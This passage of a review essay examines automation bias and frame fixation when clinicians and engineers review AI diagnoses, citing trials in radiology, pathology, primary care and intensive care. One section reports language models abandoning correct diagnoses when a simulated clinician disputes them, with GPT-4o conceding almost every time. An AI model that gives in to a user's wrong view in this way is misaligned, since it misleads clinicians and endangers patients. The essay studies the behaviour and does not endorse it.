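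That agreement doesn't show influence either. PreA and the specialist may both have been right, or may have made the same mistake independently. The researchers could have had PreA interview some patients without showing the specialist its report. If those specialists had agreed with the report as often as the specialists who saw it, the report probably didn't influence the ones who saw it. Without that comparison, the trial is compatible with almost any amount of influence on individual diagnoses.

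The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a PreA report. They then saw the patient for just over three minutes, compared with nearly four and a half for patients who had not used the chatbot. Fifteen seconds is enough to read a diagnosis but hardly enough to weigh the evidence for and against three. But the specialists could also check the diagnoses while seeing the patient, so the short reading time doesn't prove that they failed to check.

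### Engineers and software failures

Investigating software failures is similar to diagnosis, and AI systems now propose causes to the engineers who do it, too. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates failures in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers. Six engineers from one on-call team assessed the agent. The paper reports that engineers verify each command in the agent's fixes before running it.

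This habit is sensible, but it tests the treatment rather than the diagnosis. Suppose the agent attributes a crash to too little memory and proposes a command that allocates more. An engineer can confirm that the command is valid and safe without asking whether memory was the problem. If a faulty update caused the crash, she has accepted the AI's wrong frame despite checking its work carefully. Similarly, a physician can check that an acne cream is safe for a patient without asking whether the patient has rosacea instead.

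The evidence comes from one team assessing a tool built in its own organisation, and the paper acknowledges that this may have made the engineers more positive about the tool. The researchers did not deliberately give the engineers wrong causes to test who would accept them.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in heavy vehicles, had experts rate an AI's suggested causes in 12 cases. Its estimate of which parts of the system contributed most assumed that an engineer goes down the ranked list and stops at the first cause she accepts. Nobody observed engineers doing this. If they do, a plausible wrong cause at the top could end the search before they reach the right one. That would be premature closure, since the engineer would not have had to explain anything away. Neither paper shows how often engineers accept a wrong diagnosis.

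### Where reviewers look

The most detailed record of what reviewers do comes from intensive care, although it concerns drug doses rather than diagnoses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own.

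The researchers had made up the recommendations, and two of the six each physician saw were dangerously high or low. The physicians said that if a machine were about to give the doses automatically, they would stop it in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones.

These physicians did far better than Qazi's, but their task differed in ways that would have helped them. An extreme dose is easier to recognise than a plausible wrong diagnosis. The physicians had also examined the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, so they had a precise expectancy for it to violate. Festor and colleagues didn't vary this order, so their study can't show how much it contributed to the physicians' success.

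Nineteen of the physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They fixed their gaze on the AI's screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. But they did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found no outward sign that the physicians tried to work out why the AI had gone wrong.

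In the theory's terms, these physicians questioned the AI's proposal without seeking new data. They may not have needed any, since they had just examined the patient. Failing to seek new data would be risky for someone who sees the AI's answer first, because she would have no earlier examination to compare it with. If she didn't check the chart, she would miss any facts in it that contradicted the AI.

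Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the same recordings in more detail in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Physicians blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI's screen as while looking at the chart, monitor and patient. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have studied the AI's output less closely than the clinical information. The researchers found no strong evidence of a link between how much physicians looked at things and how far the AI swayed them. If influence came simply from failing to look, the physicians who looked least should have been swayed most, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed such a pattern.

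Physicians could also be influenced by AI advice they rejected. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician's dose moved towards the AI's, as a share of the initial gap between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so some physicians may have refused to let the AI give a dangerous dose but still moved their own dose towards it. This would be anchoring, which can happen without the physician accepting the AI's view of the patient. The physicians whose doses moved most after unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior colleague's opinion, so some of them seem to have been unsure of their new dose.

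Eye tracking can show whether a physician looked at a fact, but not how she interpreted it. A reviewer who attributes a patient's flushing to the hot summer will have looked at the same line of the questionnaire as one who takes it as evidence of rosacea. Nagendran and colleagues chose eye tracking partly because asking physicians to think aloud can change how they approach a task. But researchers can record how a physician explains away a contrary fact only if the physician says or writes the explanation. Rudolph could identify fixated anaesthesia trainees because she had recordings of what they said as well as what they did.

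The limited evidence on how reviewers reason leans slightly towards shallow checking. The intensive care physicians did not return to the clinical facts, and Google's reviewers put much of their effort into the wording and the plan. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, which traced how physicians reached their conclusions, found that wrong diagnoses often resulted from a failure to monitor their own reasoning. That could mean that the physicians did not check, or that they did not notice they were explaining away contrary facts. The researchers in these studies did not report how often a reviewer who accepted a wrong diagnosis had first seen the contrary fact and explained it away, so fixation is possible but has not been shown.

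### Taking an answer and taking a frame

Reviewers adopt wrong AI answers often enough to matter. In the wound study, they did so in around two in five cases where the AI was wrong, and the Qazi trial's results are consistent with a similar rate. Both rates depend on the study design. The physicians and nurses in one study had no warning that the AI could be wrong, and the researchers in both planted far more errors than a good system would make.

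It is less clear that reviewers take over the AI's frame. It would help to test the theory's first prediction, that an early diagnosis affects which facts reviewers look for, but none of these studies tests it properly. Qazi's physicians proposed next steps, which could reveal a frame, but the marks for those steps are not reported separately from the overall score. The specialists in the PreA trial could ask any question and order any test, but the researchers counted the tests without comparing which ones the specialists ordered.

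But a defender of the claim could say this about any reviewer who knows the disease. A fairer test would use a disease that the reviewers had never studied. The AI would give its diagnosis and reasoning for one patient, and the reviewers would try to predict that patient's next test result or pick out a finding that didn't fit. If they did better than reviewers who had seen only the name of the disease, the AI would have given them at least part of a frame.

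## Whether it matters who proposes a diagnosis first

If a wrong diagnosis is harder to drop the earlier a reviewer sees it, clinicians who see an AI's answer at the start should repeat more of its mistakes, and accept more of its correct answers, than those who see it after making their own diagnosis. To test this, researchers need to use the same AI and cases in both orders and report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong. The trials with planted errors did not vary whether clinicians saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis.

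### X-rays of dogs

The closest thing to such a test is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%.

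The AI-first group reported 71% of the flagged findings and the clinician-first group 65%. Findings close to the threshold show the flag's influence more clearly. The AI-first group reported 48% of the findings that the AI had scored just high enough to flag and 20% of those it had scored just too low, a gap of 28 points. In the clinician-first group, the figures were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. That group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of its gap must come from differences between the X-rays themselves. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group are a fair estimate of how much an early flag adds to the gap.

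Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where they could be surest of the right answer:

| Share of answers correct | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |
| Clinician-first | 94% | 66% |

As predicted, seeing the AI's answer early helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. But the differences are small, and with 19 radiologists they could easily be due to chance. If they are real, AI-first review gains two points where the AI is right and loses four where it is wrong, so it produces more correct answers whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, but only 7% of the findings were present, so software that never reported anything would have scored 93%.

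The order made almost no difference to findings that needed urgent care. Both groups reported about two-thirds of the urgent findings that the AI flagged. The AI-first group reported 76% of the less serious findings it flagged, compared with 65% for the clinician-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. As with the wound photographs, each answer concerned a single feature, so the study is better evidence of anchoring than of frame fixation.

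### From Tool to Teammate

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders using whole diagnoses. In this randomised trial, 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote their own answers, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them. The AI could also compare its own diagnoses with the physician's and briefly critique each.

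The clinician-first group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, while the AI-first group scored 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from −1.7 to 7.6, so AI-first review could be clearly better or slightly worse. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a five-point one.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), though the two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the physicians were mostly reading good advice, and the result fits the idea that a correct diagnosis is less persuasive when it comes late. The confidence interval is probably too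 narrow, because the researchers used a simple t-test for this comparison, which ignores that each physician contributed several cases.

The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), describes the results as hypothesis-generating. Neither version gives separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial provides little evidence on whether an early mistake is harder to drop. Late advice also sometimes did harm. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI, but fell in 12.

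### When the AI's answer follows the clinician's

The order also changed what the AI wrote. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three diagnoses that a clinician-first physician had proposed in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

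This makes the trial harder to interpret. Clinician-first physicians may have revised less because they had already formed a frame, or because the AI's answer differed less from their own. It also makes the second opinion less useful. If the physician in the chest-pain case types "heart attack" and the AI lists it, she may think she has independent confirmation when the AI has only repeated her diagnosis.

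Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's list of diagnoses affects the diagnoses an AI model gives. They used 61 published cases, simulated clinicians and 21 versions of eight models. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often than they did unprompted, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, every model improved, though some of the improvement probably came from copying the list.

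The researchers also had the simulated clinician dispute the model's diagnosis, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The table shows how often three of the model's versions conceded.

| Model | Switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one | Switched from the correct diagnosis to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

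GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument, so a clinician would learn little from getting it to agree. GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which works through intermediate steps before answering, nearly always kept a correct diagnosis but also kept a wrong one about three times in four. Keeping wrong diagnoses this often resembles fixation, although the experiment did not examine how the model handled contrary facts. Newer models have since replaced both and may behave differently.

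If a model is easily swayed by the user's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its diagnosis before sharing one's own. Clinicians can still diagnose first and write down their answer without showing it to the AI.

### Early suggestions to family doctors

Early suggestions made British family doctors more accurate, which seems at first to contradict the prediction. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) gave 297 doctors nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, a disease more common than the real one could explain some of the symptoms. The doctors read a short introduction, then asked for any more information they wanted.

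One group of doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of diseases that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. A third group had no list. The early list raised accuracy from 63% to 69%. Doctors who saw the late list scored 65%, which was not reliably better than having no list.

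These lists were very different from an AI's single diagnosis. The early list had 17 diseases on average, in random order, and always included the right one. It did not favour any of them, so the doctors had no single frame to fixate on and could compare rival frames before settling on an answer. The prediction therefore applies to a system that names one diagnosis early, but not necessarily to one that names many.

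The late list gives some support to the other half of the prediction, that a correct diagnosis is less persuasive once a doctor has formed a frame. But the researchers compared each list only with no list, not with the other list, and the four-point difference between the two lists could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the doctors may just have been reluctant to reopen a consultation they had finished.

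Kostopoulou and colleagues also found that the lists did not affect how much information the doctors gathered. The researchers counted the doctors' questions and timed them but did not compare what they asked, so this finding does not contradict the theory's claim that a frame guides what people look for. A doctor who thinks of ovarian cancer may ask different questions from one who thinks of irritable bowel syndrome, even if both ask the same number.

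In a later study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 family doctors held mock consultations with actors. They saw six patients with their usual software and then, on a later day, six with a program that listed possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and visits were not significantly longer. Practice could explain the gain, since the program always came second, but the doctors showed no sign of improving within either session, so the program is the likelier explanation. The study did not test showing the list later in the visit, so it supports early suggestions but does not show that their timing mattered.

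The same paper describes earlier work in which family doctors thought aloud. Those who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were significantly less likely to diagnose it at the end. This would be expected if first hypotheses steer the rest of the consultation, but the doctors who mentioned cancer early may also have been better at recognising it.

### An assistant that listens in

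Newer systems make suggestions throughout the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 family physicians in Madrid. Each physician interviewed 20 simulated patients by voice. In about half of the 260 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation, suggested questions and displayed a changing list of diagnoses. At the end of each consultation, the physician named up to three diagnoses.

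The physicians' lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. Their first choice was also right more often with the assistant (57% compared with 48%), but that difference could be due to chance. The physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

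To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the physician. The PreA trial lacked this comparison. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the assistant visible and 19 of 47 (40%) with it hidden.

The assistant may have caused about eight of the 29 matching errors. At the 40% rate in the hidden comparison, the physicians would have made about 21 of them anyway, because a case that misleads the software often misleads a physician too. Even the remaining eight are uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 17 percentage points with a confidence interval from −3 to 37.

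The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do harm in the easiest, where accuracy was 7.7 points lower with it. But the researchers called a case easy if physicians without the assistant had done well on it. Some of those physicians will have been lucky, and the group with the assistant would not share that luck, so the assistant would look harmful in "easy" cases even if it had no effect.

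The study can't show whether the physician's or the assistant's frame came first. The assistant worked only from the conversation, so the physician had probably begun forming a view before any useful suggestion appeared. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded only the physicians' final diagnoses, so a physician who dropped a correct diagnosis for the assistant's wrong one can't be distinguished from a physician who was wrong from the start.

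### Keeping a diagnosis against a correct AI

If early frames persist regardless of who supplies them, clinicians who start with their own wrong diagnosis should often keep it when a correct AI disagrees. This happened with the dog X-rays, where radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

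The GPT-4 trial described earlier, in which the model alone outscored the physicians who could consult it, may not be another example, because many of the physicians may never have seen the answers that earned the model its high score. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) left the physicians to write their own questions to the model, but tested the model alone by giving it the full case with instructions the researchers had refined over several rounds.

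Everett and colleagues used the same six cases and marking scheme as the earlier trial. Physicians without AI scored about the same as before, and so did the AI alone. This time, though, physicians with AI pasted the whole case into a system with prepared instructions, and they gained 7 to 10 points, compared with 2 in the earlier trial. The physicians' greater experience with AI or changes to the software may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that poor use of the tool explained much of the original gap.

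Training might also help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which physicians with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. All of them had completed the same kind of training, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, not of the training. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

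In other studies, the clinicians certainly saw the AI's advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, the physicians read advice from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians shown a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient.

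Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians will change their decisions in response to AI rather than anchor on their first ones. The physicians did change some decisions, but their average number of wrong answers out of four fell only from about 1.8 to about 1.1 after they saw the advice, a reduction of about 40%. The paper does not report how often the advice was correct when a physician ignored it, and all four questions concerned a single patient.

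### Forty-two orthopaedic physicians

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on how often clinicians reject a correct AI diagnosis. In the study, 42 orthopaedic physicians in China diagnosed 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease. Later the same day, they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnosis for each case, with five alternatives and a short explanation, and answered again. The model's first choice was right in 36 of the 40 cases.

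| Before seeing the AI | After seeing the AI | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 808 |
| Wrong | Right | 435 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

Half of the wrong answers became right, so most of these physicians cannot have been closed to the AI's suggestions. But 437 answers stayed wrong. The AI was wrong in four cases, which can account for at most 168 of these answers, one for each physician in each case. So physicians gave a wrong final answer at least 269 times when the right one was on the screen. That is at least 38% of the times the physician started out wrong and the AI was right.

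The zero in the last row is weak evidence that physicians keep a correct diagnosis when the AI disagrees. The AI could lead them to abandon one only when it was wrong, which happened in four cases. Most of the physicians had already misdiagnosed those four on their own, so few had a correct diagnosis to abandon. In one of the four, the right disease was among the AI's five alternatives, and most of the senior physicians chose it in the second round.

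Li and colleagues did not ask the physicians why they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions. Some of the 437 may have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. The strict scoring also counted "dystonia" as wrong when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia", so a physician could have moved most of the way towards the AI's answer without getting any credit.

### Fixation, distrust or effort

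Poor use of the tool can't explain the results of the orthopaedic study or the dog X-ray study, because in both the AI's answer was already on the screen. Fixation, discounting of advice and saving effort are harder to tell apart as explanations.

The orthopaedic physicians had reason to be cautious. Their instructions stressed that the AI might be wrong and told them to rely on their own expertise. Rare diseases are also usually the wrong answer in ordinary practice, so a physician who habitually doubted them would have rejected correct suggestions here. The instructions for the dog X-rays also warned that the AI's confidence scores might not be true probabilities.

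The effort of revising an answer may also have mattered. Radiologists had to reopen an X-ray they had finished and reconsider some of its 33 findings, which Fogliato and colleagues point out takes extra mental work. They also found that clinician-first radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely than AI-first ones to want a colleague's opinion. That could reflect greater confidence in their own reading or less interest in the disagreement.

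The contrast between the two studies suggests that confidence matters. Radiologists reading familiar kinds of image changed about one disputed answer in 20, while orthopaedic physicians facing diseases they seldom see corrected half their errors. Morrison and colleagues' model would produce this difference, because in it doctors give contrary cues less weight when they find their own diagnosis more plausible. But rational physicians would also defer more on diseases they know little about, so the difference does not show whether doctors who keep their diagnoses are fixated or justifiably trust their own judgement.

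An experiment could separate fixation from discounting of advice by giving some clinicians a colleague's wrong diagnosis and letting others form their own. All would then see the AI's correct diagnosis. If clinicians defend the colleague's diagnosis as firmly as their own, the frame itself must be hard to drop. If they give up the colleague's diagnosis easily but keep their own, they are discounting advice. None of these studies included that comparison. They show that clinicians often keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI offers the correct one, but not that clinicians do so by explaining facts away.

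### How much the first frame counts

The diagnosis proposed first has an advantage, but clinicians sometimes reject it. AI-first radiologists, who saw the AI's flags from the start, still rejected 29% of them. Radiologists who answered first almost never reversed themselves. This suggests that clinicians hold on to their own frames more firmly than to a machine's, but the comparison isn't exact because the AI-first radiologists could see the X-ray at the same time as the flags and may have formed their own view just as early.

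Order also seems to matter less than how clinicians receive the AI's answer. In Everett and colleagues' study, changing who went first changed overall scores by about three points, which may have been due to chance. Giving physicians the AI's full analysis, rather than having them question a chatbot, may have mattered at least as much.

The prediction therefore has modest support for correct diagnoses. Clinicians accepted good advice somewhat more readily when they saw it early, at least for the decisions that matter most. For wrong diagnoses, which matter more for safety, the evidence is a four-point difference among 19 veterinary radiologists.

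## What makes reviewers question an AI diagnosis

The third prediction was that experts would catch more of an AI's errors because they have richer expectancies. Breast imaging is the best place to check this, because several research teams have shown the same cases, with right and wrong AI suggestions, to readers with different amounts of training.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

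| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. In those cases, the most experienced radiologists gave the right grade more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

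In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect of training among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented cases, each a written report of a breast scan followed by an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate was wrong in about half the cases each resident saw, typically by about 40 percentage points. Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77% of cases with a correct estimate and 45% of cases with a wrong one. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% and 89%.

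Each group had only ten people, so the true effect could be much smaller. But using written reports had an advantage over real mammograms, because the reports described every finding and nobody could miss a lump. The early-stage residents often accepted the estimate despite being given facts that contradicted it.

Even when residents put a case in the right BI-RADS category despite the AI's wrong estimate, 19% of the time they still followed its error when they chose the next step. This is automation bias without frame fixation, since these residents acted on the AI's error while keeping a correct view of the patient.

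Experience protected readers less in other studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the AI's grade came first, the least experienced readers followed the altered grades in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, though each group had only two readers. The order made little difference across all six readers, who followed the altered grades in 36% of cases when they saw the AI's grade first and 34% when they read the image first. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that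 the system was unreliable.

### Knowledge or self-confidence?

Experts might resist wrong advice because they notice more that doesn't fit, as the theory holds, or simply because they trust themselves more than the machine. Nine readers looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, provide a useful comparison. They read 20 brain scans with and without AI in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the readers rated the scan as unremarkable this often:

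| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without AI, the groups did equally well on these scans, so the experts' resistance can't be due simply to more accurate reading. They may have had another explanation for the marked spot. One of the false marks was on an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. A reader who recognises it has a rival frame for the mark, which a reader who merely saw nothing wrong lacks. This fits the theory well, but each percentage comes from 30 readings by three people, and experts who were just more confident would have produced the same figures.

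Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured experience and confidence separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers scored the change between each expert's two estimates as a fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption of the AI's figure). The average score was 0.51.

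More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience. Experts also relied on it less when they were more confident in their unaided estimate, by 0.03 for each step on a five-point scale, though this effect was only borderline significant. Because the analysis included both factors, confidence about each image can't fully explain the effect of experience. That effect could still reflect a general distrust of software. The reliance score is also imperfect because it counts moves away from the AI's figure as reliance.

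The residents' trust ratings also suggest that knowledge leads reviewers to question the AI. Advanced residents gave the AI's correct estimates a median trust rating of 5 out of 5 and its wrong ones 1, while early-stage residents gave 4 and 3. A resident who distrusted machines in general would have rated both low. But the advanced residents may have settled each case themselves and then rated the AI by whether it agreed with them. They put 88% of cases in the right BI-RADS category with a correct estimate and 85% with a wrong one, so the correct estimates barely helped them. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a resident took a second look at a case or confidently dismissed the AI's estimate.

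Richer expectancies explain these results slightly better than self-confidence does. But none of these experiments directly tested the more specific prediction that experts would have an advantage mainly when a case contained a fact only an expert would find surprising, because none compared cases with and without such a fact.

### Ten seconds per slide

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown.

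Experts reversed correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown. In 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, an expert who had correctly placed an image above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The mistakes were larger with the countdown, on average 28 percentage points from the true figure compared with 19 without it.

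Some of those reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI. People who make an estimate from the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number, and the experts never did a second round without AI for comparison. The 7% is also a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among the cases where such a reversal was possible.

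Saving effort explains the greater reliance at least as well as fixation does, since using a number already on the screen is the quickest way to finish. A time limit might do more harm when a diagnosis takes minutes to unravel, but estimating cell percentages in ten seconds can't test that. In Morrison and colleagues' model, a moderate doctor who starts 80% sure of a wrong diagnosis needs about nine minutes to drop it, so a reviewer with five minutes per case would approve it while she was still on her way to finding the error.

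### Showing where the AI looked

The fourth prediction was that an AI's reasons would make contrary facts easier to explain away.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known test, a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians saw chest X-rays with an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of them also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the AI.

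Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the colours lay over the patient's bones rather than the lungs.

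The theory does not easily explain this. Every clinician knows that pneumonia is in the lungs, so a highlighted collarbone should plainly violate an expectancy. But the surprising fact was about the software, not the patient. To make use of it, a clinician needs some idea of how an image model goes wrong, which is the second of the two lines of reasoning Miller describes. Medical training gives clinicians many expectancies about disease but very few about software. A clinician who has no expectancies about software may take the coloured patch for a harmless quirk and go on thinking about the patient, whose symptoms fit pneumonia well enough.

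Pesapane's team got the opposite result. When the AI's grade came first, radiologists followed 36% of the altered grades without heatmaps and 18% with them. When the AI's grade came second, they followed 34% without heatmaps and 17% with them. The heatmap session was always the last of three, so practice may explain part of the drop.

The two experiments may also have tested different things. Jabbour's heatmaps showed what the biased model had used, which revealed its flaw. In Milan, the researchers altered the AI's final grade. If they left its heatmaps unchanged, the colours still marked the evidence behind the original grade, and a radiologist who followed them would often have been looking at facts that contradicted the altered grade. On that reading, a heatmap helps reviewers by leading them to facts about the patient that contradict the AI's diagnosis, but not by revealing a flaw in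 the AI.

Heatmaps may do little when nobody has tampered with anything. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when the researchers added a visual explanation, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

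### Written reasons and citations

Language models give reasons in sentences, which are much closer to knowledge shields. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that written explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, though the participants were not reviewing diagnoses. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

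Written explanations did not help people reject wrong answers in either study, which is consistent with the fourth prediction. This is only weak support, because an explanation could make an answer more persuasive without explaining away any particular contrary fact. None of these experiments ran the stronger test of comparing two explanations of equal length, only one of which accounts for the contrary fact.

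Inconsistencies did prompt doubt, as the data/frame theory predicts. When an explanation contradicted itself, participants in the 2025 study relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Readers can notice that two sentences disagree without knowing anything about software. They don't get this cue when a model's explanation is fluent and consistent but wrong.

Citations give reviewers something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, most of them about diagnosis or treatment. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

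| | Found at least one passage supportive | Found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: took the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row shows both effects of a supplied reason. Physicians who checked the passages and judged them inadequate nearly always resisted the wrong answer, but those who thought a passage supported the wrong answer abandoned a correct one about two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, and that their physicians did not reliably tell the difference.

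The row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously, much as family doctors read neutral findings in favour of their leading diagnosis. In that case, the favourable rating would be a result of the changed frame, not its cause.

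### How sure the AI sounds

In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, 17 of 22 participants raised concerns about AI making mistakes confidently. One surgeon said a junior doctor's mistakes are usually noticeable, sometimes because the doctor sounds uncertain, but an AI may give a wrong answer with confidence and a junior "may not feel able to question it". When a model states everything in the same assured tone, reviewers can't use hesitation as a cue that something doesn't fit.

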